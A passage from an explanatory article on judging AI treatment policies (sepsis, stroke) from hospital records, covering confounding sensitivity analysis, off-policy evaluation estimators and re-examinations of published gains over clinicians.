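A common solution is to enter a copy of each patient under every strategy that fits their data at time zero. The analyst stops following a copy when the patient's care departs from its assigned strategy, then weights the remaining copies to make up for those no longer followed. An early death counts under every strategy the patient was still following. This does not remove confounding, because doctors still chose who got which treatment.

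### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Sensitivity analysis measures how much hidden confounding it would take to change a conclusion. In the 200-patient example, treating everyone differs from usual care only for the 100 untreated patients, 70 of whom recovered. Standardisation predicts that 82 of them would have recovered with the drug, which gives a risk ratio (RR) of 82/70, or 1.17. The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, converts this ratio into a required strength of confounding:

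E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.17 + √(1.17 × 0.17) ≈ 1.62

Suppose doctors gave the drug more often to patients with strong family support, which nobody recorded. That support could explain the drug's whole advantage if it were 1.62 times as common among treated patients as among untreated patients of the same severity, and made recovery 1.62 times as likely. If either link were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

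Severe disease was four times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones, and mild patients recovered at least 1.8 times as often as severe ones. A hidden factor much weaker than severity could therefore overturn the result. The E-value also depends on whether the analyst counts patients who recovered or those who did not. Counting those who did not, 18 against 30, gives an E-value of 2.72 from the same data.

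A second approach puts bounds on the policy's value by assuming that hidden factors multiply or divide each patient's odds of treatment by no more than a stated amount. In the example, 20 mild patients received the drug and 80 didn't, so the odds were 0.25. With a limit of 2, an individual mild patient's odds could be anywhere from 0.125 to 0.5, or a chance of treatment between 11% and 33%.

In the worst case for the drug, 20% of the untreated mild patients would fail to recover if they took it, twice the 10% among mild patients who did take it. Of the untreated severe patients, 25% would recover on the drug, half the 50% among treated ones. The untreated group would then have 69 recoveries, 64 mild and 5 severe. Adding the 58 recoveries among the treated gives 127 out of 200, or 63.5%, just below the rate under usual care.

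| Largest multiple allowed | Recovery if everyone is treated |
|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | 70% |
| 1.5 | 66.3% to 73.0% |
| 2 | 63.5% to 74.5% |
| 3 | 58.7% to 76.0% |
| No limit | 29% to 79% |

The policy stays ahead under any hidden confounding up to a multiple of about 1.9. These ranges don't include the effect of chance, which is considerable with 200 patients. Even with no hidden confounding, the 95% interval for the 6-point lead runs from about −1 to 13 points.

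Neither E-values nor bounds can detect a hidden confounder or measure how strong it is. An E-value of 1.62 is reassuring only if clinicians can't think of a confounder that strong, and choosing the multiple for the bounds also takes judgement. Neither method catches other errors, such as immortal time or a treatment label that covers several treatments. With repeated decisions, the bounds can become too wide to be useful. A multiple of 2 at each of 13 decisions allows a combined distortion of up to 2¹³, or 8,192.

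### How closely do emulations match trials?

The most direct test of these methods is to compare their results with those of randomised trials. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the RCT-DUPLICATE project's attempt to reproduce 32 drug trials from US insurance claims, with adjustment for more than 100 patient characteristics. Adjustment often made a large difference. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the hazard ratio for cardiovascular events was 0.87, while the claims data gave 0.57 before adjustment and 0.82 after it.

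The correlation between the trial results and the claims results was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The claims estimate fell within the trial's 95% interval in 66% of cases. Removing one or two possible outliers produced correlations between 0.44 and 0.86, so the overall correlation depends partly on a few trials. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design the researchers could copy closely and 0.53 for the other 16, though they made this split after the fact.

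Three of the diabetes trials show how confounding can remain after extensive adjustment. Each compared a new drug with a placebo. Doctors don't prescribe placebos in ordinary practice, so the claims analyses compared patients starting the new drug with patients starting an older, much cheaper type of drug. The trials found essentially no effect on cardiovascular events, with hazard ratios of 1.02, 0.98 and 1.00. The claims analyses estimated 0.90, 0.89 and 0.81, and all three intervals excluded 1. Wang and Schneeweiss had expected some bias because claims data capture patients' social and economic circumstances poorly.

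The emulations also included control outcomes, for which the drugs' effect was already roughly known. A comparison of two heart drugs, for example, should show no difference in hospital admissions for pneumonia. If admissions do differ, the two groups probably differed in something besides the drug they took. Of 35 such checks, 83% gave the expected result. But five of the six failures came from emulations that agreed well with their trials, so a failed check doesn't show that the main result is wrong.

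A wider review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), found weaker agreement. Across 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies, the correlation was 0.58, and it was 0.83 among the 62 pairs with closely matched designs. Overall, emulations did not consistently find larger or smaller effects than the trials, although they did for some outcomes.

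Both projects give only limited support to evaluations of AI policies. Drugs accounted for 99 of the 106 pairs, and Wang and Schneeweiss chose trials whose treatments, outcomes and main confounders they could measure in claims data. Most of their comparisons were between two active drugs. A study of that kind has one main decision to adjust for and an obvious time zero, the first prescription. A policy for sepsis or depression involves a series of decisions, each with its own possible confounders.

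AI policies often share the features that caused problems in the drug studies. Wang and colleagues report that a later analysis of 29 RCT-DUPLICATE pairs linked much of the disagreement to three features of the trials, one of which was starting treatment in hospital. Sepsis is also treated in hospital, although hospital records contain the drug data that insurance claims lack. Eleven of the original 32 trials used a loading dose or adjusted doses over time. Few patients in ordinary care had followed those schedules, so Wang and Schneeweiss compared people starting each drug and assumed that doctors had adjusted the doses well. An evaluation of an AI dosing policy can't make that assumption, because it is testing the dose adjustments themselves.

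Overlap also shrinks with every decision. If doctors independently chose the AI's treatment 80% of the time at each of 13 decisions, about one patient in 18 would have received it every time.

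## How is an untried policy's value calculated from records?

Even if consistency, no unmeasured confounding and overlap all hold, an analyst still has to estimate the candidate policy's value from records of clinicians' decisions. This is called off-policy evaluation. The analyst can give extra weight to patients who received the treatments the policy would have chosen, predict how all patients would fare under the policy, or combine the two. These methods agree on the 200-patient example but can give very different answers on real hospital records.

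### Weighting the patients who match

Importance sampling starts with patients whose recorded treatments the candidate policy could also have chosen. These patients aren't typical, because clinicians had reasons for treating them as they did, so the analyst reweights them to resemble the whole group. At each decision, the analyst divides the candidate's probability of choosing the recorded treatment by the clinicians' probability of choosing it. A patient's weight is the product of these ratios:

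w = [π(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / π_b(a_T|s_T)]

Here s and a are the state and treatment at each decision, π is the candidate policy and π_b is the clinician policy. If Gᵢ is the total reward of patient i and there are n patients, the estimated value is

V = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ) / n

In the 200-patient hospital, the candidate policy treats everyone. Doctors gave the drug to 20% of mild patients, so each treated mild patient gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and stands in for five mild patients. Each treated severe patient gets 1/0.8 = 1.25, and untreated patients get zero. Of the treated patients, 18 mild and 40 severe ones recovered:

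V = (18 × 5 + 40 × 1.25) / 200 = 140/200 = 70%

Standardisation gave the same answer. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that importance sampling is unbiased even with a single patient's record. Being unbiased only means the errors would cancel out over many repetitions. One treated mild patient who recovers would give an estimated recovery rate of 500%, and any untreated patient would give zero.

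Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

V = (w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Both formulas give 70% here because the weights add up to 200. Suppose instead that doctors had the same 20% chance of treating a mild patient but happened to treat 30 of the 100, of whom 27 recovered. The plain formula then gives 92.5%, and the weighted one gives 74%. The weighted estimate always stays within the range of outcomes that patients had. It is biased in small samples, but the bias shrinks as the number of patients grows. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2021) tested 33 methods and found that weighted versions tended to be more accurate than plain ones despite this bias.

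The effective sample size (ESS) shows how much information is left after weighting:

ESS = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For the 200-patient hospital, the effective sample size is 200² / (20 × 5² + 80 × 1.25²) = 40,000/625 = 64, or 32% of the original sample. Only 20 mild patients account for half of the total weight.

When the ESS is very small and most patients survive, a weighted average tends to be too high, because the few patients who dominate it are probably survivors. This may explain the high value Matsson and colleagues obtained for random sepsis treatment, where the ESS was only 1.6 and about 86% of patients survived. Sun and Tang (2025) saw the same pattern across many learned policies in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. Estimates were close to 100 for policies with a small ESS and declined as the ESS rose.

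### Why long treatment sequences are hard

The hospital's doctors made one decision per patient. If they had made five such decisions, each independent of the others, the effective share of the sample would be 0.32⁵, or about 0.3%. Records of 10,000 patients would then be about as informative as records of 34. With 13 decisions, the average in the sepsis data that Gottesman and colleagues used, it would take about 2.7 million patients to get an effective sample size of one.

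Sun and Tang showed the problem in real records by dividing the same 18,377 intensive-care stays into steps of one, two, four or eight hours. In their validation data, the ESS reached more than 350 with eight-hour steps but only about 80 with one-hour steps. Shorter steps give a policy more chances to depart from what the doctors did. Longer steps reduce these chances but lump together treatments given hours apart.

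Accuracy depends on how much the two policies differ as well as on the number of decisions. In one comparison, Voloshin and colleagues found that a longer sequence made estimates about 10 times less accurate, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies made them 100 times less accurate. Rhee's stroke policy involves only two decisions, yet its ESS was 0.21% of 44,894 patients, or about 94. Clinicians had chosen the most common of the six treatments 35 times as often as the rarest. Rhee suggests not relying on importance sampling when the ESS is below 10% of the sample.

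The problem is worse for a policy that recommends only one treatment at each decision, because a single mismatch with the treatment given reduces a patient's weight to zero. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) describes a common remedy called softening. The analyst evaluates a slightly different policy, which follows the candidate's recommendation with a probability of, say, 99% and otherwise picks another treatment. Sun and Tang used 90% and assigned the remaining 10% according to the clinicians' estimated treatment probabilities. Over 13 decisions, a policy softened in this way would defer to the clinicians at least once in about three-quarters of stays, so its score partly reflects their choices.

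### Estimating the clinician policy

In the 200-patient example, the clinicians' probabilities come from counts. Real patients differ in dozens of measurements, so analysts train a model to predict the probability of each treatment from the patient's state. The model needs to be well calibrated, meaning that among patients with a predicted 20% chance of receiving a treatment, about 20% should actually have received it.

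Errors in small probabilities matter most because the analyst divides by them. If the model estimated mild patients' chance of getting the drug at 10% instead of 20%, their weights would double to 10. Weighted importance sampling would then give a recovery rate of 77%, and the plain version would give 115%. Errors also multiply over a sequence of decisions, so overstating every ratio by 20% inflates a patient's weight almost elevenfold after 13 decisions.

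A model can also predict the recorded treatments too well. If it memorised them, it would assign a probability near 100% to whatever each patient received. All treated patients would then have a weight of about 1, and the weighted estimate would return to the confounded 58%. One precaution is cross-fitting, or training the model on some records and applying it to others. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) did this for an AI health coach. The predicted probabilities had an average calibration error of about 16 percentage points for the coach's choice of tool and 5 for its style.

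Knowing how doctors work can help in modeling their treatment choices. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis often stay on the same drug, so Matsson and colleagues used separate models for the first treatment, whether to switch, and what to switch to. This halved the calibration error compared with a single decision tree. Using separate models didn't help in sepsis, where treatment is continuous. Sun and Tang estimated probabilities from the treatments of the most similar patients. They reported only these results because a neural-network version led to a low ESS. But a low ESS can correctly indicate poor overlap, so a model that raises it isn't necessarily more accurate. They acknowledge that researchers have no accepted standard for judging these models.

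Analysts often clip the weights, which means replacing any weight above a limit with the limit itself. This makes estimates more stable but biases them towards the clinicians' results:

| Largest weight allowed | Estimated recovery if everyone is treated | ESS |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 70% | 64 |
| 3 | 65% | 84 |
| 1.25 | 58% | 100 |

These are weighted importance-sampling estimates for the 200-patient hospital. As the limit falls, the ESS rises and the estimate gets worse, so a high ESS after clipping doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. Published limits vary widely. The health-coaching study capped weights at 50. Sun and Tang raised the cap with the length of the sequence, to about 1,400 for 20 steps. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* by Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) limits the ratio at each decision to 20,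 but the product of ten such ratios can still reach 10 trillion.

### Predicting outcomes instead

Direct regression extends standardisation to patients who differ in many measurements, without using weights. The analyst replaces the recovery rate in each group with a fitted model, then averages the model's predictions under the candidate policy's choices. For the 200-patient hospital, this is the same calculation as standardisation.

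Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) extends this to a series of decisions. It estimates a function Q(s, a), the expected total reward if a patient in state s receives treatment a now and follows the candidate policy afterwards. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a regression that predicts the reward immediately after each recorded treatment.
2. For each recorded decision, add that reward to the predicted value of the patient's next state under the candidate policy.
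3. Fit a new regression to these totals, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predictions cover the whole course of treatment.
4. Average the predictions for patients' first states, using the treatments the candidate would choose.

In symbols, the target for each decision is

target = r + γ × [π(a′₁|s′)Q(s′, a′₁) + π(a′₂|s′)Q(s′, a′₂) + …]

where r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state and the a′ terms are the treatments available there.

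In the invented sepsis example, fluid at noon gives 80% of patients normal blood pressure by four o'clock. Suppose the candidate policy gives everyone fluid at noon, then a vasopressor to those whose pressure is still low at four. Of patients with low pressure, 70% survive with a vasopressor and 50% without. Of those with normal pressure, 90% survive without one. FQE first estimates these survival rates, then uses them to calculate the policy's expected survival rate from noon: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%.

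FQE can still use a patient who received fluid at noon but no vasopressor at four to help estimate the effect of the fluid. Importance sampling would give her zero weight if her blood pressure was low at four, because the candidate policy would have given her the vasopressor. FQE makes better use of long records and doesn't need a model of the clinicians' decisions. But it assumes that the recorded state contains everything relevant from the patient's history, and errors in predictions for later time steps carry over into those for earlier ones. Rhee acknowledges that the fitted model may be unable to represent the shape of the true values.

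Poor overlap is also harder to notice with regression. If no severe patient had received the drug, importance sampling would have no treated severe patients to weight. A regression would still predict a recovery rate for them, perhaps by extrapolating from mild patients, and a reader could not tell from the rate alone that it was a guess.

### What doubly robust estimation protects against

Doubly robust estimation starts with the regression's predictions and uses weights to correct them. For a single decision, the estimate is the average over patients of

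predicted outcome under the candidate + w × (actual outcome − predicted outcome for the treatment received)

Suppose the analyst's regression wrongly assumes that the drug helps mild and severe patients equally. Fitted to the 200 patients, it predicts that 94% of mild patients and 49% of severe ones would recover with treatment, an average of 71.5%. The real rates among treated patients were 90% and 50%, so the predictions were 4 points too high for mild patients and 1 point too low for severe ones. The weighted correction is

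(20 × 5 × −4 + 80 × 1.25 × 1) / 200 = −1.5 points

This brings the estimate back to 70%. The method also works when the regression is right but the treatment probabilities are wrong. If the analyst wrongly assumes that every patient had a 50% chance of treatment, weighting alone gives 58%, while the doubly robust estimate stays at 70%.

| Outcome regression | Clinician policy | Regression alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
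|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Wrong | Right | 71.5% | 70% | 70% |
| Right | Wrong | 70% | 58% | 70% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 71.5% | 58% | 71.5% |

With enough data, a "doubly robust" estimate is thus accurate even if one of the two models is wrong, but hidden confounding can still bias it. If the hospital hadn't recorded severity, the analyst would correctly find that half of all patients received the drug and that 58% of those patients recovered. Both models would fit the records perfectly, and the doubly robust estimate for treating everyone would be 58%, which would look worse than the 64% who recovered under usual care.

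For a series of decisions, the analyst adds a correction at each decision, multiplied by the patient's weight up to that point, so unstable weights make the estimate unstable. Voloshin and colleagues found that doubly robust methods sometimes did worse than regression alone, particularly when outcomes were partly random, the policies differed greatly or the analyst had to estimate the clinician policy from limited data. Those conditions are normal in hospital records. Doubly robust methods did better with plenty of data or when the regression model was badly wrong.

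### Comparing the estimators

Researchers can measure an estimator's accuracy only if they know the policy's true value, so they usually test estimators on artificial problems. Tang and Wiens used a sepsis simulator with five patient variables and eight treatment combinations. They trained 96 candidate policies, estimated the value of each from 10,000 simulated records, and compared the estimated ranking with the true one using rank correlation, which equals 1 when the two orders match. They repeated this ten times.

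| Method | Average rank correlation with true values |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Fitted model of patients | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust, using FQE | 0.64 |
| The learning algorithm's own values | below 0.3 |

This 2021 result helped make the case for using FQE to choose between policies. Because FQE requires a new set of models for each candidate, Tang and Wiens proposed first using weighted importance sampling to shortlist policies. Applying FQE to a shortlist of 24 worked at least as well as applying it to all 96, except when there were very few records.

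The test was easier than evaluating policies from real hospital records, however. The simulated clinicians mostly chose treatments at random, which guarantees good overlap, and the records had no missing or inaccurate measurements. A method can also rank policies well without estimating their values accurately. The fitted model of patients ranked the policies fairly well even though it gave almost every one a value near zero. A good ranking can be enough for choosing between candidates, but a comparison with usual care needs an accurate value.

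Voloshin and colleagues also found no method that was always best. Across eight artificial problems, including a video game, fitted Q evaluation (FQE) came within 10% of the best result in 23.7% of conditions. A hybrid that switches between FQE and doubly robust estimation did so in 30%. How to choose between policies remains unresolved. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, a 2025 study co-written by Tang and Wiens, notes that researchers still have no standard way to choose the settings of these learning algorithms.

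Many researchers now report several estimates of a policy's value. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026), for example, uses four. Zhao recommends treating agreement between estimators as a diagnostic check, because they share assumptions. If a confounder is missing from the records, they can all give the same wrong answer. Estimators may also share calculations. Pei and colleagues used the same FQE predictions in both their FQE and doubly robust estimates, yet they regard agreement between the two as more informative than either alone.

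### Why the winning policy looks too good

A learning algorithm's own estimate of the value of the policy it has learned is usually too high. In each state, the algorithm picks the treatment with the highest estimated value, so it tends to pick treatments whose estimates are too high by chance. Suppose 25 treatments are equally good and each estimate has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest estimate will then be about 10 points too high on average. The algorithm uses that inflated value to estimate the value of earlier decisions, where it again picks the highest estimate.

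In *DeepEN*, a study of tube feeding in intensive care, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain that the problem is worse with fixed records because the algorithm can't correct an overestimate by trying the treatment. They used one model to choose the treatment and another to value it, and they penalized high values for treatments that clinicians rarely gave. These common remedies reduce the bias, but the algorithm's own values are still not an independent evaluation. In about 450 training runs on stroke records, Rhee found that such values were 5 to 131 times as large as the FQE estimates. FQE avoids this particular bias because it evaluates a fixed policy and doesn't search for the highest value at each step.

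Researchers can reintroduce the bias when they compare many finished policies and report the best. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, a study of mechanical ventilation, generated 500 candidate models and selected the one with the highest lower confidence bound. If 500 policies were exactly as good as the clinicians and their errors were independent, the best estimate would be about three standard errors too high. Even the lower end of its 95% interval would typically be about one standard error above the clinicians' value. The real candidates came from overlapping data, so their errors were correlated and the effect was probably smaller. The usual solution is to choose the policy with one set of patients and estimate its value with another set that was not used to train or choose it.

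### When confidence intervals are too narrow

Many studies calculate confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the same patients and redoing the calculation. If analysts redo only the final step, they leave out much of the uncertainty. Pei and colleagues resampled their 500 test patients but kept the fitted models fixed, so their intervals don't reflect errors in those models. They also kept the number of deaths the same in every sample, which removes chance variation in mortality.

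Some of the FQE intervals that Sun and Tang report are so narrow that they exclude their own estimates. One policy has an estimated value of 94.38 and an interval of 94.69 to 94.90. That interval is 0.21 points wide on a scale where 100 means everyone survives. Even the survival rate that clinicians achieved in a test set of this size, about 2,750 stays, would have an interval roughly 1.8 points wide. Researchers couldn't plausibly know the results of an untried policy more precisely than the results of the care patients received.

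Bootstrapping also can't reveal outcomes that are missing from the sample. If the only three patients who matched a policy all survived, every new sample containing any of them would give 100% survival. Repeating an analysis on overlapping subsets of the same patients causes a related problem, because the results are not independent. Rhee's significance tests use 15 such results, from three rounds of cross-validation with overlapping training sets. Rhee discusses a correction, which raises the smallest effect the study could reliably detect.

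High-confidence off-policy evaluation calculates a lower bound that the policy's true value should exceed with, say, 95% confidence. For the 200-patient hospital, a bell-curve approximation gives a bound of about 62% around the weighted estimate of 70%. Hoeffding's inequality works for any distribution shape, provided that patients are independent and no weighted outcome exceeds 5. It gives a bound of 27% for the plain estimate. Both bounds are below the 64% recovery rate under usual care. With five decisions, weights could reach 3,125 and the Hoeffding bound would be useless.

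*Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* reports that the lower bound on its sepsis policy's value exceeded the clinicians' average reward. This is a stricter test than comparing two averages, but it treats the clinicians' average as exact. The researchers also used this method to select their best model, so selection bias may affect the bound. The bound also does not account for hidden confounding.

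### Policies designed for evaluation

Researchers can also avoid some of these problems by choosing a policy that the records can support. Matsson and colleagues did this with a policy that always gives the treatment clinicians chose most often in each state. In rheumatoid arthritis, its ESS was 406 out of about 780 patients, compared with 3 to 7 for policies from reinforcement learning. In sepsis, it was 64 out of 2,297, compared with 2 to 19. When the sepsis policy could give any of the three most common treatments, in proportion to how often clinicians gave them, the ESS rose to 629.

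Another policy chose whichever of the most common treatments had the best average outcome. With the top three arthritis treatments, the estimated value rose from 0.7 to 3.2, but the effective sample size (ESS) fell from 406 to 17. A policy closer to current practice is easier to evaluate but leaves less room for improvement. Hidden confounding could also inflate the estimate, since a treatment may have better outcomes simply because healthier patients received it.

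Pei and colleagues limit how far their policy can depart from clinicians' practice by fixing the number of suggestions it chooses from. They trained a language model to imitate clinicians' sepsis doses, drew eight suggestions from it at each decision, and used a separate model to pick the best. No treatment can therefore become more than eight times as likely as it was under the imitation model. This limit is useful for one decision, but over ten decisions the combined probability could still differ by a factor of about a billion. The limit is also relative to the imitation model, which may itself differ from the clinicians.

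Their doubly robust estimate of the policy's value is 0.214 higher than that of a fitted model of the clinicians (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300), where survival scores +1 and death −1. Ignoring the small discount for later rewards, this means mortality would fall by about 11 percentage points. Only 15.2% of the test patients died, so the policy would have to prevent about 70% of deaths. An effect that large would be extraordinary for a change in fluid and vasopressor doses, which makes an error in the evaluation more likely.

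### Turning a value into mortality

If the reward depends only on survival and has no discount, simple arithmetic converts a policy's value into mortality. With other rewards, some researchers estimate mortality from a curve. Tan and colleagues gave 15 points for survival and took away 15 for death, with smaller rewards for keeping glucose, phosphate and sodium within target ranges. They estimated the expected reward for each stay under the clinicians' care, grouped stays with similar estimates, and plotted the death rate in each group. On this curve, the candidate policy's estimated value of 9.48 corresponded to 18.8% mortality, while the clinicians' value of 8.11 corresponded to 22.8%. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* uses a similar method.

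The 18.8% is not a direct estimate of mortality under the new policy, because the curve shows how mortality differs between patients under the clinicians' care. Patients with high expected rewards were largely less ill to begin with. The new policy would treat the same patients differently, and the curve can't show how many of them would then survive.

The blood-test rewards could also distort the mortality estimate. They were scaled to total about 3 points in a typical stay, and the candidate's lead over the clinicians was 1.37 points. In principle, better blood-test results could account for the whole lead even if no more patients survived, and the curve would still convert it into 4 percentage points lower mortality. Tan and colleagues note that the curve gave 22.8% mortality for clinicians, close to the 22.5% of patients who died, but this checks the curve only for the clinicians' policy,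 whose records produced it.

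## Do reported gains over clinicians survive re-examination?

Confounding, poor overlap or selecting the highest-scoring of many policies can inflate a policy's estimated value. Researchers have tested whether several published gains over clinicians hold with a different method, reward or group of patients.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known claim concerns the AI Clinician, a sepsis treatment policy that Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. They trained it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions in MIMIC-III, a public database of records from a Boston hospital, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to other US hospitals. According to Luo and colleagues, who later rebuilt much of the set-up, the records are divided into four-hour blocks, from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it. The patient's measurements place her in one of many clusters, and the policy picks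 one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses for that cluster. The reward depends only on survival to 90 days. Sun and Tang note that most later sepsis studies kept the four-hour blocks.

Using weighted importance sampling, Komorowski and colleagues estimated that the AI policy's average value was higher than the clinicians'. They also reported that, in the second set of hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the AI recommended.

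The second finding is easy to grasp, but a harmful policy can produce it too. Here are 1,000 invented patients:

| Vasopressor given | Patients | Deaths | Deaths if nobody had received the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 60 (10%) | 60 (10%) |
| Low dose | 250 | 60 (24%) | 90 (36%) |
| High dose | 150 | 60 (40%) | 100 (67%) |

A policy of never giving vasopressors would raise overall mortality from 18% to 25%, yet mortality is lowest among patients whose treatment matched it. Of the 600 patients who received no vasopressors, 10% died, and mortality rose to 24% and then 40% as doses increased. The untreated patients survived more often because doctors withhold the drug when patients are less ill.

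The AI Clinician tailors its advice to the patient's cluster, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Patients who received more than the recommended dose may have been sicker than others in their cluster. Those who received less may include dying patients, because doctors withdraw vasopressors when care becomes palliative. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes this source of confounding. For these reasons, mortality could be lowest near the recommended dose even if changing the dose had no effect.

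The same 2026 study audits two sepsis models, MedDT and HCT-RL, for reliance on patterns in past treatment. On MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database, and without retraining, sensitivity to these patterns was 0.10 for MedDT and 0.01 for HCT-RL, a wider gap between the models than on the original data. A model that has learned to continue a withdrawal of treatment might recommend withdrawal for a patient who could have survived. Low sensitivity makes that error less likely, but it doesn't show that patients would live longer if treated as the model recommends.

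The AI Clinician's first claim, about average value, relied on weighting and clusters, so the warnings Gottesman and colleagues published that same year about never treating sepsis and about repeated clustering apply to it. In 2019, Russell Jeter and colleagues instead examined what the AI Clinician would have advised for individual patients, which an average value can't show.

The developers answered reviewers of their work that year with a longer account of their methods. Three of the developers, Komorowski, Aldo Faisal and Leo Celi, also co-wrote the 2019 guidelines with Gottesman, so the critics and developers agreed on many of the risks. The exchange produced no new evidence about how patients would fare under the policy.

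### How the set-up can decide the winner

Luo and colleagues studied how much such results depend on researchers' choices. In more than 17,000 evaluations on MIMIC-III sepsis data, the performance of learning algorithms varied considerably with the evaluation method and the framing of the problem. Under some combinations of evaluation method and reward, random dosing beat the learned policies.

Earlier researchers made different choices at almost every stage. Some used weighted importance sampling, some used variants of doubly robust estimation, and others used regression alone. Some grouped patients into clusters while others used the measurements directly, and some rewarded only survival while others added clinical risk scores with varying weights. Two studies of much the same patients could therefore both report gains while measuring different things.

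Evaluation methods that sound alike can estimate different quantities. In the direct method that Luo and colleagues describe, the analyst fits a regression to predict patients' total reward under the clinicians' policy, then uses it to score the candidate policy's choices. This estimates the value of giving the candidate policy's treatment now and returning to the clinicians' care afterwards. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) estimates the value of following the candidate policy throughout. A policy that works only if doctors follow it for several days could rank high under FQE and low under the direct method.

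Luo and colleagues also changed parts of the set-up they had taken from the AI Clinician. They replaced 90-day mortality with in-hospital mortality, which they expected to be more closely related to the doses. They excluded patients with gaps in their records, where earlier analyses had treated the time steps before and after a gap as consecutive. They removed the fluid given in the current four hours from the patient's state, because it is part of the treatment decision. Otherwise, a model of the clinicians' choices could take the fluid dose directly from the state, and weighting would no longer correct for confounding.

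The choice of reward can matter just as much. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* compares seven sepsis policies based on three reward definitions, used singly and in combination. Estimated mortality ranged from 11.3% to 17.2%, against 14.5% for clinicians. Four policies did better than the clinicians, one did the same and two did worse. Researchers who reported only the best result would claim a fall in mortality of 3.2 percentage points, even though another choice of reward gives a rise of 2.7. Researchers have little to guide their choice of reward because meaningful outcomes are rare, delayed and hard to specify, as *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* points out.

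### An apparent gain in stroke

In the Korean stroke study, Rhee re-examined the study's own gain over clinicians by changing the reward. The policy chooses among six combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins, and was trained with conservative Q-learning, an algorithm that lowers the estimated value of treatments clinicians rarely gave. Under the standard reward, FQE estimated that the policy outperformed the clinicians by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). When Rhee added a penalty for patients whose symptoms worsened within 72 hours, the lead grew to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

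Rhee then built a model to predict each patient's Rankin score at three months and subtracted the prediction from the actual score, so the reward depended on how much better patients did than predicted. After Rhee made the same adjustment to the penalty for early worsening, the lead was 0.0025 (p = 0.291).

| Reward | Estimated lead over clinicians | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 |
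| Standard, with predicted prognosis removed | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to 0.0077 |
| With penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 |
| With penalty, predicted prognosis removed from the final score only | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| With penalty, predicted prognosis removed from both parts | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 |

The same thing happened with disability at one year, where the lead fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

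Even before it disappeared, the gain was only 0.0101, or about 0.06 of a point on the Rankin scale, equivalent to one patient in 16 improving by a single point. There was also little room for improvement, because more than 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots, were already receiving anticoagulants. A sequential method also had little new information to use, since 98.3% of the recorded state hardly changed between the two decisions.

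Other results gave the gain little support. In an earlier screen with a common reward, Rhee tested nine configurations of five kinds of algorithm, and none was reliably better than the clinicians. For the policy trained on the standard reward, a doubly robust estimate differed from the FQE estimate by 0.055, eight times the reported lead. Weighting could not resolve the difference because the largest weight was nearly a quadrillion. The learning algorithm's own value estimates could not resolve it either because they were far too high.

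### Why did the stroke gain disappear?

Rhee attributes the gain to "reward-embedded confounding". On this account, the final reward partly reflects how ill patients were at the start, and the evaluation mistakes that severity for a benefit of treatment. But severity in the reward cannot do this by itself. Let b be any part of the reward that depends only on a patient's condition at admission. Both policies start with the same patients, so b adds the same average amount, E[b], to each value:

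[V(candidate) + E[b]] − [V(clinicians) + E[b]] = V(candidate) − V(clinicians)

Suppose half of patients have an expected Rankin score of 1 and the other half have an expected score of 4. Under the clinicians, the two groups average 1 and 4. Under the candidate policy, they average 0.9 and 3.9. The overall averages are 2.5 for the clinicians and 2.4 for the candidate, so the candidate leads by 0.1 points. Subtracting each patient's expected score changes these averages to 0 and −0.1, and the lead is still 0.1. Subtracting predicted prognosis should therefore leave a fixed policy's true lead unchanged, so something else must have changed the estimate.

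The lead may have shrunk partly because the policy itself became more cautious. Rhee trained a new policy for each reward, and removing predicted prognosis from the standard reward raised the effective sample size (ESS) from 0.21% of the sample to 2.5%. The new policy therefore makes different choices, probably closer to the clinicians' own.

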